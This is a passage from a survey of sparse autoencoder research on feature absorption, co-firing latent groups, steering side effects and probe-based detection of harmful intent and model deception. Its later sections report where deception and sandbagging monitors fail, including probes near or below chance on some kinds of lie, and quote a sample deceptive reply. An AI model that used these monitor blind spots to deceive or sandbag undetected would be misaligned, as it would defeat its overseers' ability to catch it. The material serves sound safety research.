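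*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) reports average scores before pruning of 0.084 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.100 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.429 for Mistral 7B. Other latents thus contributed about 8% of the first-letter signal in Gemma 2 2B and 43% in Mistral 7B. The Mistral figure covers only three layers and comes from a different researcher's dictionaries, so the gap may have little to do with the models. Within Gemma 2 2B, the score averaged 0.067 in the first 18 layers and 0.121 in the last eight, which the 2024 method could not measure.

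A latent can have poor recall even when its absorption score is low. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also finds that absorption grows with width and sparsity. But in its ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active latents, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbed the rest. An auditor who relied on one of these latents would miss many cases that the absorption score does not include.

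### How many latents a concept needs

The first-letter task tests one kind of concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled each sentence for four concepts to see whether a latent that responds to one also affects others. Their grammar generates sentences with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). It produced more than 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

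They ran the sentences through Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and compared several SAE designs with dense probes. They used public SAEs trained on ordinary text and trained others on the generated sentences. They also made some pairs of concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often in the training data to see whether the SAEs would confuse them.

Two of their measures separate questions that are easy to confuse. Disentanglement is high when each latent helps to predict only one concept. Completeness is high when each concept depends on only one latent. To compute them, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the latents and recorded how important each latent was for each concept. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of latent $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$, and $Q_{ij}$ the share of concept $j$'s importance that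 belongs to latent $i$. With $K$ concepts and $N$ latents,

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} Q_{ij}\log_N Q_{ij}.$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A latent that is equally important for two of the four concepts has a disentanglement of 0.5. A concept that depends equally on 10 latents in a dictionary of 100 has a completeness of 0.5.

All the SAE designs had high disentanglement, meaning that most latents encoded one concept, and relatively low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many latents. This makes auditing harder, because a latent that responds only to sentiment can still carry just part of the model's representation of sentiment.

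Mueller and colleagues trained k-sparse probes with increasing values of $k$ to estimate how many latents a concept needs. For most SAE designs, improvement levelled off at around 10 latents, where the probes did nearly as well as a dense probe, which reads the full activation vector. With ReLU SAEs, the probes were still improving between 10 and 50 latents. These results show that a classifier improves as it reads more latents, not that a single latent detects nothing. Dense probes still outperformed the best single latents, usually by a wide margin, and the researchers recommend supervised methods when the concept is known in advance.

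Ten is best read as a minimum, because a probe can stop improving noticeably while many rare latents still hold small parts of the concept. In the first-letter task, latents beyond the first or second typically raised the F1 score by less than 0.01. An absorbing latent such as the one for "short" covers a single word, so adding it barely changes the score.

### Steering one concept and measuring the others

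If most latents serve one concept, steering with a latent might be expected to change only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took each value, such as "science" or "past tense", and chose the latent with the largest estimated influence on a probe for that value. They clamped this latent at five times its highest activation in the training data and kept the reconstruction error. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the probability of every value changed.

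Let $\Delta_{i\to j}$ be the change in the log probability of value $j$ after steering with the latent for value $i$. Independence and selectivity are

$$I_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i\to i}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{j\to i}|}, \qquad S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i\to i}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{i\to j}|},$$

where the sums include only values of other concepts. (More science necessarily means less news, so that change does not count as a side effect.) Independence is high if "science" responds mainly to its own latent. Selectivity is high if the latent for "science" changes little besides science. Neither score has an upper limit of 1.

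The table gives the average scores for SAEs trained on data in which the concepts were almost uncorrelated. The best score for any single value is in brackets. A shift SAE is trained on the differences between the activations of two sentences.

| Score and model | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Shift SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, Pythia-70M | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.28 (0.76) |
| Independence, Gemma 2 2B | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |
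| Selectivity, Pythia-70M | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.33 (0.85) |
| Selectivity, Gemma 2 2B | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.30 (0.75) |

An average selectivity of 0.30 is poor. The three concepts other than "science" have seven values between them. If the "science" latent had a selectivity of 0.30, the changes in those seven values would add up to 3.3 times the intended change, so each would average nearly half the intended change. The highest average selectivity, 0.62, came from shift SAEs on Pythia-70M when concepts were strongly correlated in the training data. On Gemma 2 2B, the same design scored only 0.25 under those conditions.

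The latents did increase the values they were chosen for. When steered with the science latent, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. The side effects do not seem to come from the probes, which performed at chance level on concepts other than their own. Some may come from clamping the latents at five times their maximum, a value they never reach naturally. Either way, high disentanglement did not predict selective steering, and a latent that responds to only one concept can still change several others when clamped.

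### Steering with two latents at once

Mueller and colleagues also clamped two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum accounted for 93% to 100% of the variation in the combined effect on a probe's score ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). They call latents with this property disjoint, and stress that disjoint latents can still have side effects.

Additivity would let people who steer with a group of latents predict the group's effect by testing each latent alone, but it would not make the group more selective. Suppose two latents each raise the score for science by 2 and the score for past tense by 1. Together they raise science by 4 and past tense by 2, so the side effect is still half the size of the intended effect. The group is more selective only if the side effects cancel, for instance if the second latent instead lowers the score for past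 tense by 1.

The experiment paired a latent for one concept with a latent for another, such as science and positive sentiment, so it does not establish that the effects of latents for the same concept add up in this way. Latents that share a concept may have overlapping directions, and later layers may use them as alternatives. Suppose that either of two latents is enough for the model to recognise a positive review. Ablating only one of them changes nothing, so the separate effects add up to zero, but ablating both removes the model's ability. Clamping latents at high values would not reveal this redundancy.

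The method also favours additivity to some extent. Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total, so part of a steering vector reaches the final layer unchanged, and a linear probe scores the sum of two vectors as the sum of their scores. The perfect results for shift SAEs probably reflect this directly, because those SAEs were trained on the final layer, the same layer as the probes. The result is more informative for the other designs, whose latents came from a middle layer. Additivity is still not guaranteed, since the ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B deviated from it slightly ($R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.94 for one of the two values tested).

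### Spelling and grammar as stand-ins for deception

The first-letter task is especially prone to absorption. Every word starts with exactly one letter, so any latent for a specific word can absorb the direction for its first letter. Deception also includes narrower concepts, but nobody knows how many of them have their own latents or how often they occur. The score of 0.084 for first letters is therefore weak evidence of how much of deception a single latent would miss, and the figure for deception could be higher or lower. The task also requires a model that represents spelling well. Gupte and colleagues left Pythia-70M out of their absorption results because it had too few detectable first-letter features.

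Generated sentences have a different weakness. A classifier can often label them correctly from vocabulary alone. In the grammar of Mueller and colleagues, negative sentences use words such as "criticizes", "condemns" and "rejects", and fantasy sentences mention evil sorcerers. Some of the ten or so latents may therefore represent particular words rather than parts of a broader concept. Mueller and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the concepts themselves have more than one dimension. They acknowledge that four concepts in a narrow range of text are a small sample, and say they aim to find out why steering fails rather than how often.

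Other researchers have begun to use a wider range of labels. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the first-letter test to families of concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses images that people have labelled with their attributes, and matches each attribute both to a single latent and to a set of latents. Each latent in a set can have low recall as long as the set covers the attribute. Another test uses pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute to check that the matched latents respond to that attribute and not to something that usually accompanies it.

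Comparable pairs are harder to make for deception. The same false sentence is a lie if the speaker knows the truth and a mistake if the speaker does not, so the wording alone is not enough to label it. For a language model, a researcher would first have to establish what the model represents as true, and that judgement could be wrong. Any count of missed cases would then include labelling errors as well as errors by the latent.

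## What maps of co-firing latents show

Researchers can record which latents fire together without labelling any text, even for concepts that are hard to label, such as deception. Latents that share a concept may fire on the same tokens, so an auditor who has found one could use a map of co-firing latents to find the others. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom drew these maps for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, in what seems to be the first study to ask whether latents that fire together must also be interpreted together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) had mapped co-firing a little earlier, but it counted latents as co-firing if they fired within the same block of 256 tokens, and it looked for broad regions, such as one for code and mathematics.

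### From counts to groups

For each pair of latents, Clarke and colleagues counted the tokens on which both fired. Raw counts favour latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, because these coincide with nearly everything. The researchers therefore used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does:

$$J = \frac{N_{AB}}{N_A + N_B - N_{AB}} .$$

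Suppose latents A and B each fire on 100 tokens and share 60 of them. Their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. If latent C fires on 10,000 tokens, including all 100 of A's, then A and C share more tokens than A and B do, but their similarity is only 100/10,000, or 0.01.

The researchers then linked the latents in a network and deleted the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 members. Many latents ended up with no links, and the others formed small groups. Two latents can belong to the same group without ever firing together if a third latent links them.

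To find out what a group of latents represents, researchers collected tokens that activate the group and recorded each latent's activation on each token. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these activations vary most. If plotting the tokens along those directions separates them by meaning, the latents' combined activity carries that meaning.

### Latents that mean something else in combination

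One group in the first layer of GPT-2 small has eight latents for days of the week. Seven fire on one day each, and the plot arranges the days in a ring in calendar order. The eighth links the other seven. It fires on "Tuesday", and also on the other days when the token has no space in front of it, about as strongly as the latent for the day itself, so in combination with a day latent it marks the missing space. Judged only by the texts that activate it most strongly, it would look like a second latent for "Tuesday".

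An auditor who examined this latent alone would label it "Tuesday", and the label would be wrong most of the times it fires. Ablating it to remove Tuesday would also change the activation vector for "Monday" or "Friday" wherever the space is missing. Clarke and colleagues found the same arrangement for months. In other groups, the linking latent separated "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, or "German" from "Germans".

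On a balanced set of prompts, one latent in a Gemma 2 2B group responded most to "first", while two others fired about equally on all the ordinal words. The three look like duplicates because they all fire strongly on "first".

Sometimes the meaning depends on the relative strength of two latents. In another Gemma group, which fires on the word "of", one latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of". The phrase tends to be "many of" when the first is stronger and "almost all of" when the second is. A monitor that only checks whether each latent exceeds a threshold would miss this distinction. However, these two latents are easy to interpret separately, and someone who knew both meanings could have guessed what their mixtures mean.

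### A group that omits one of its members

A group of latents in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B fires on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". To see whether the model treats "one" differently, Clarke and colleagues trained a dense probe to detect all ten words. They found a single direction for all ten, and the latent whose direction matched it best fires most strongly on "one", so the group was missing the best single match for the concept.

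The latent for "one" is missing from the group of number latents because it rarely fires on the same tokens as the others, not because pruning removed a strong link by mistake. Clarke and colleagues suspect feature absorption. The group of months also omits May, although the dictionary has a latent for it.

When a concept is split into latents that fire on separate cases, a co-firing map doesn't link those latents. An auditor who started from a latent for one kind of fraud could follow every link on the map and still miss the latent for another kind.

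Clarke and colleagues argue that to predict and correct unsafe behaviour, researchers need "an exhaustive understanding of all routes to unsafe behaviour", rather than only features that correspond to one part of the behaviour or to certain contexts. The argument is sound for anyone who wants to rule a behaviour out, since one unmonitored route is enough for it to occur. But the missing latent for "one" means that co-firing groups cannot provide a complete list either, and the study did not include a group for any unsafe behaviour.

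### Smaller groups in wider dictionaries

Most latents in the groups were interpretable on their own, although the linking latent for days was an exception. Each of the seven day latents fires only on its day, and latents for different uses of "how" (as a question, for manner or for degree) mostly fire only on those uses. This makes the researchers optimistic that people can interpret most latents one by one.

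The groups also became smaller and rarer as dictionaries grew. Clarke and colleagues compared seven dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 49,152 latents. In the larger ones, fewer pairs of latents fired together more often than expected by chance, and a smaller share of latents belonged to any group, though this share eventually levelled off. Their explanation is that a small dictionary has to represent a red circle by combining general latents such as "red" and "circle", while a large one has room for a latent for red circles.

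The decline in co-firing helps interpretation, but less clearly helps detection. A latent for red circles may absorb "red", so that the separate "red" latent stops firing on red circles and the pair disappears from the map. Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, so some of the decline may come from concepts that have been split in a way the map does not show.

Clarke and colleagues think groups caused by ambiguity may persist or even grow. When it was unclear whether "how" introduced a question or a statement, several of its latents fired at once. They suggest that latents might also fire together when a model is choosing between two courses of action, which would interest an auditor, but they did not test this. They found the groups in Gemma 2 2B less interpretable than those in GPT-2 small. On tokens that activated a Gemma group, the most active latents were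 often outside that group.

### Opposed pairs of dense latents

Some latents, called dense latents, fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and some researchers had suspected that they were a fault of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so it takes two latents to cover both directions of a single line.

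To find the pairs, they gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $w$ stands for encoder weights and $d$ for decoder directions. If both cosines are −0.96, the score is 0.92. (Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers found none among the dense latents.) Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

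Two latents with opposite encoder weights seldom fire on the same token, so a co-firing map would separate them even though they reconstruct one direction between them. It would also link unrelated dense latents. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 30% of tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 by chance, compared with 0.005 for two that each fire on 1%.

The pairs reflect structure in the model's activations. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of all dense latents from the activations of a late layer in Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of other latents did not prevent them from forming. Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries also accounts for such pairs.

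Some dense pairs track a token's position in a sentence, and one tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others have no fixed meaning, so no single label would suit their latents. In one text, the two latents of a pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer; in another, the same two seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Steering towards one latent moved the model's continuation towards whatever that latent had tracked in the same text. A language model judged 2–5% of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are mixtures of sparse ones.

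### Sets that change with wording and retraining

If a concept corresponds to a set of latents, an auditor might record the set on a few examples and look for it elsewhere. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested how stable such sets are. They recorded the latents that fired on a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel", then added adjectives and looked at the same noun again. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should keep firing. The share of latents lost is

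$$R = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|},$$

where $S_0$ is the set that fired on the noun alone and $S_k$ the set that fired on it after $k$ adjectives. If 60 latents fire on "shovel" and 40 of these still fire in "yellow shovel", a third are lost.

Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the loss was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with each added adjective and often with the depth of the layer. SAEs trained on artificial data did much better. When two known features occurred together, the active latents closely matched the combined set of latents that were active for each feature alone, if the dictionary was wide enough.

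Absorption is probably only part of the explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed similar losses. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that overlap between latent directions accounts for the whole effect. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. At the noun, about 80% of these had encoder scores near zero, and only a few had strongly negative ones. Some losses may be correct, since a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should stop firing when an adjective separates the two words. The lost latents were also slightly harder to label than those that remained, so they may not mainly be the ones an auditor would choose. Still, a monitor that requires every latent in a recorded set to fire would miss many cases after small changes in wording.

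*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines 27 public SAEs and finds that the active latents change more as edits to the prompt get stronger. The median rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the size of the change was 0.95 for punctuation, 0.74 for irrelevant context and 0.50 for a formatting wrapper.

Retraining an SAE from a different random start also changes its latents. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), many latents rarely reappear in another training run, but the region of activation space they occupy together does reappear. A group can be more stable than its members if researchers define it by the space it spans rather than by a list of latents.

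### Direct and indirect links

Latents can fire together because they represent the same concept, or because their concepts often appear in the same texts. Bhalla and colleagues point out that raw counts of co-firing don't separate these two cases. In their small test of grouping methods, the correlation between activation strengths failed to recover the groups. Using the probability that one latent fires when another fires worked about as well as their Ising model.

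High overlap can also be a sign that latents duplicate each other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which studies image models, treats latents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 as potentially redundant. About 1,700 latents in one dictionary passed this threshold.

Other measures miss different relationships between latents. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) links latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one latent fired reduces uncertainty about whether the other did. The paper keeps the top 1% of pairs and obtains 814 groups of at least four latents. In principle, mutual information also detects latents that fire together less often than chance would predict, but the signal is tiny when the latents are rare. Two latents that each fire on 1% of samples and never together score only about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

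Conditional dependence graphs are meant to remove indirect links. Suppose latents for viruses and for laboratory equipment often fire together only because both topics appear in biology texts, which also activate a general biology latent. Once the biology latent's activity is known, the virus latent reveals nothing more about the equipment latent, so the graph does not link them. The usual method comes from *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006). It predicts each variable from all the others, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and links it to those with nonzero coefficients.

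*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 conference paper, applies this approach to Gemma Scope dictionaries, using web pages and a data set on hazardous biology. The graphs had few links, changed little when the researchers resampled the data, and often connected latents with related meanings. Neither raw correlations between activations nor the similarity of decoder directions explained the graphs well. Some of the structure was specific to one data set, so a map based on ordinary web pages may lack links that matter in biology. The statistical guarantees of the 2006 method assume normally distributed variables, but latent activations are mostly zero.

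### Co-firing and cause

Even a direct link in such a graph does not establish that the model uses the two latents together. If two latents fire on exactly the same tokens, later layers might use both, only one, or neither, and the co-firing counts would be the same in each case. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) therefore uses two graphs, one showing which concepts occur together in a body of text and another showing how the model computes with them.

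Latents that often fire together do not necessarily interact strongly. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder can add an extra term when particular latents fire together. The strength of these interactions was almost uncorrelated with how often the latents fired together ($r = 0.06$). In an ordinary SAE, the covariance between latents correlated strongly with co-firing ($r = 0.82$). But PolySAE learns its interactions by reconstructing activations, so they are not evidence of what later layers do either.

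Showing that co-firing latents cause a model's behavior requires intervening on them. Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ablated and amplified groups of co-firing latents, which changed a model's answers in predictable ways. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents on a token and measured the model's response. Although all 16 fired together, the sum of their separate effects explained most of the variation in many settings. Including interactions between pairs improved the predictions in all 18 main settings, usually by a small amount.

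## Tests of detection with one latent, many latents and no dictionary

A monitor only has to detect whether a concept is present, so researchers can judge it by its errors on labelled examples without knowing how later layers use the latents. The most informative tests compare a single latent, a k-sparse probe and a dense probe, which needs no dictionary, on the same examples.

Most of these tests report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, a detector can have a high AUC and still have poor recall at the low false-alarm rate that a monitor needs.

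### Harmful intent in user prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in user prompts. They expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than a dense probe, which has more ways to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to stop a model from refusing) to some harmful prompts. A prompt still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. They also embedded harmful-looking text in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation.

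A shifted test set of 3,850 examples came from other sources, including AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. It used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A detector that had learned to recognise the training jailbreaks instead of harmful intent would do badly on it.

The detectors read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Five latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. With that many latents, the k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted set, the opposite of what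 the researchers had expected.

Part of the problem was the SAEs' training data. The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text, and training them further on chat conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. In some cases, the best single latent then performed nearly as well as the probe.

### Information spread over latents and information lost

A single latent can fail because the concept is spread over many latents or because the SAE never captured it. Smith and colleagues separated these explanations by training a linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If the probe's weights are $u$, its score (apart from a constant) is

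$$u \cdot \hat{x} = u \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(u \cdot d_i).$$

The probe therefore uses every latent and gives latent $i$ the weight $u \cdot d_i$. Spreading a concept over hundreds of latents does not make the probe less accurate. But it can't use anything in the reconstruction error $e$, while a probe on the original activations also receives $u \cdot e$. If a concept is spread over the latents and none of it is in the error, the two probes should do equally well.

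The table gives the performance lost by reading the reconstruction instead of the original activations.

| Dictionary | Training set | Test set of the same kind | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction was missing almost nothing, so single latents failed there because the concept was spread over several latents. On the shifted set, the AUC fell by 0.048, from 0.999 for the dense probe to about 0.95 for the probe on the reconstruction, which means that the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. No rule for combining the latents' contributions to the reconstruction can recover the information left in the error term.

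Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discarded relevant information. But the probe learned its weights on the training set, where it lost almost no performance, so it may have learned a direction that happens to work less well on new prompts. A second probe trained on reconstructions of the shifted set would show whether they still contain the information.

The researchers suspect several causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts imperfectly and missed some altogether. The SAE may also have latents for accidental patterns that are just as clean as those for harm, in which case nothing would lead a sparse probe to select the harm latents over the others. The researchers also considered that harmful intent might be a vague category that depends on who labels the prompts, but then the dense probe's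 success on new sources would be surprising.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

SAEs might work better for concepts other than harmful intent, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks. These included judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether a named athlete played basketball, and whether one sentence implied another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, with probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

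The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data and uses the best. When they added SAE probes to five ordinary methods, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder by using few examples, unequal classes or wrong labels, and SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

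Probes did better when they read more latents and when the dictionary had more latents firing per token. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, cite these results as evidence that the gains taper off at around 512 latents. Mueller and colleagues saw most probes level off at around ten. The difference is probably because many of the 113 tasks are harder than recognising tense or sentiment.

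For some tasks, one latent was enough. A latent for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, and another identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. The Italy latent's automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor searching the labels for Italy would have missed it. When the researchers translated the "living room" sentences into French, that latent's AUC dropped to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. In eight tasks with similar shifts, such as a new language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, dense probes usually generalised better than SAE probes.

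A single latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar data set. But when three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. On these mislabelled sentences, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then the dense probe. This is probably because a flexible classifier learns the mistakes in its labels, whereas the latent's direction was learned without labels.

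Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Those probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. With last-token probes, SAE probes won on 2.2% of data sets. Using the highest activation raised this to 19.6% in a test on 60 data sets, but the comparison was unfair because the dense probe still read only one token. Adding a dense probe that learns which tokens to weigh most reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%.

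Newer dictionaries have not changed these results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that beats the available alternatives on the probing tasks in SAEBench but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing the training objective brought no gain with one, two or five latents. The sparse-coding method in *Beyond SAEs* came close to the best SAEs with one or five latents, but this result only compares dictionaries, so it doesn't show that the gap to dense probes has closed.

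Single latents look better on SAEBench, whose probing tasks cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. In *AdaptiveK* (2025), the best single latent reached about 82% of the score obtained with all latents. This percentage makes single latents look more accurate than they are. If all latents together are 95% accurate, the best single latent is about 78% accurate, and guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task already gives 50%.

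*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when parts of SAEs were frozen at random values, the best single latent was still about as accurate as in fully trained SAEs. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A high score for the best latent therefore does not show that the SAE learned the concept. A chance match also seems especially likely to fail on a different kind of text.

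### Raising the alarm when any latent fires

A k-sparse probe needs labelled examples to set its weights. An auditor who has only a group of relevant-looking latents might simply raise the alarm whenever any of them fires. Suppose each of $n$ latents has recall $r$ and fires on a share $f$ of harmless texts, and that they fire independently within each class. The recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$ of the group are

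$$R = 1-(1-r)^n, \qquad F = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

Take ten latents with $r = 30\%$ and $f = 1\%$, and 10,000 texts of which 100 are harmful.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful texts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen latent fires | 30% | 1% | 30 | 99 |
| Any of the ten fires | 97% | 9.6% | 97 | 947 |
| At least two of the ten fire | 85% | 0.4% | 85 | 42 |

The "any" rule finds most of the cases the single latent missed, but fewer than one in ten of its alarms are correct. To bring its false-alarm rate back to 1%, the auditor would have to raise each latent's threshold until it fired on only 0.1% of harmless texts, which would lower recall.

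Requiring two latents to fire does better than using a single latent on both measures, but this result depends on the assumption that the latents fire independently. If splitting has divided the concept among latents that never fire together, the two-latent rule catches nothing, while the "any" rule works especially well: three such latents with 30% recall each would catch 90% of cases. If the latents are duplicates, neither rule improves on a single latent. An auditor therefore needs some labelled cases of the concept to measure how the latents overlap.

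### Deception

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a very large group of latents in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive reply denies it, although the prompt describes the incident.

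One test used 1,598 latents from an existing dictionary, chosen because their labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". A classifier trained on each latent's highest, lowest and average activation over a reply had an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The dense probe was also much better when both had only 300 labelled examples, where choosing relevant latents might have been expected to help most.

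An "any" rule, which flags a reply if at least one latent fires, would raise too many false alarms with a group of this size. If each of the 1,598 latents fired independently on one truthful reply in a thousand, the rule would flag 80% of truthful replies. Even with learned weights, high recall brings many false alarms. The dense probe caught most lies with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but to catch more than 99% it had to flag over 10% of truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave found that the SAE classifier needed more false alarms than this probe to reach a high recall. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, a detector with 99% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate raises about ten false alarms for every lie it catches.

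The gap may come partly from choosing latents by their labels, since the lie about the app contains no words about deceit. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) avoided this problem by giving their classifiers all 131,072 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 27B. They trained the classifiers on 1,000 DolusChat examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUC of a linear classifier.

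| Kind of lie in the test | Original activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to have some property, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The classifier trained on SAE latents did only slightly worse than the one trained on the original activations, but both were near chance on two kinds of lie and below chance on the last, where they tended to rate the honest replies as more deceptive. Moustafa and colleagues also trained separate probes on part of each test set, using the model's activations on a follow-up question about whether it had lied. These probes had an average AUC of 0.77 on both the original activations and the latents. The SAE had therefore kept most of the available signal, and the main difficulty was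 that the patterns a classifier learned from some lies did not reliably identify others.

Dense probes can also work poorly on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Restricting the probe to 8 to 15 principal components of the training activations, chosen using labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, raised the AUC by 0.22 on the harder insider-trading test and by 0.23 on sandbagging.

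A small group of directions can thus generalise better than the full activation vector, if the right group can be found. Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to pick components using descriptions of the examples at each component's extremes, without labelled examples of the new lies. This raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing principal components by description is much like choosing SAE latents by label, although the two aren't the same kind of direction, and the result varied just as much with the kind of lie.

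Separate probes for different types of deception may work better than one general detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the AUC by 0.032 with one universal probe. Matching probes to types of deception would have improved it by 0.108, although this figure comes from picking the best match after seeing the results. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they fear most and train a probe for each.

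*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for small sets of latents. The researchers asked models whether factual statements were true after telling them to be honest, telling them to deceive, or giving neither instruction. The instruction to deceive reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10%. In each layer, the researchers examined the two latents whose average activation changed most. One in layer 16 fired almost only under the honest instruction, and one in layer 32 fired almost only under the deceptive one.

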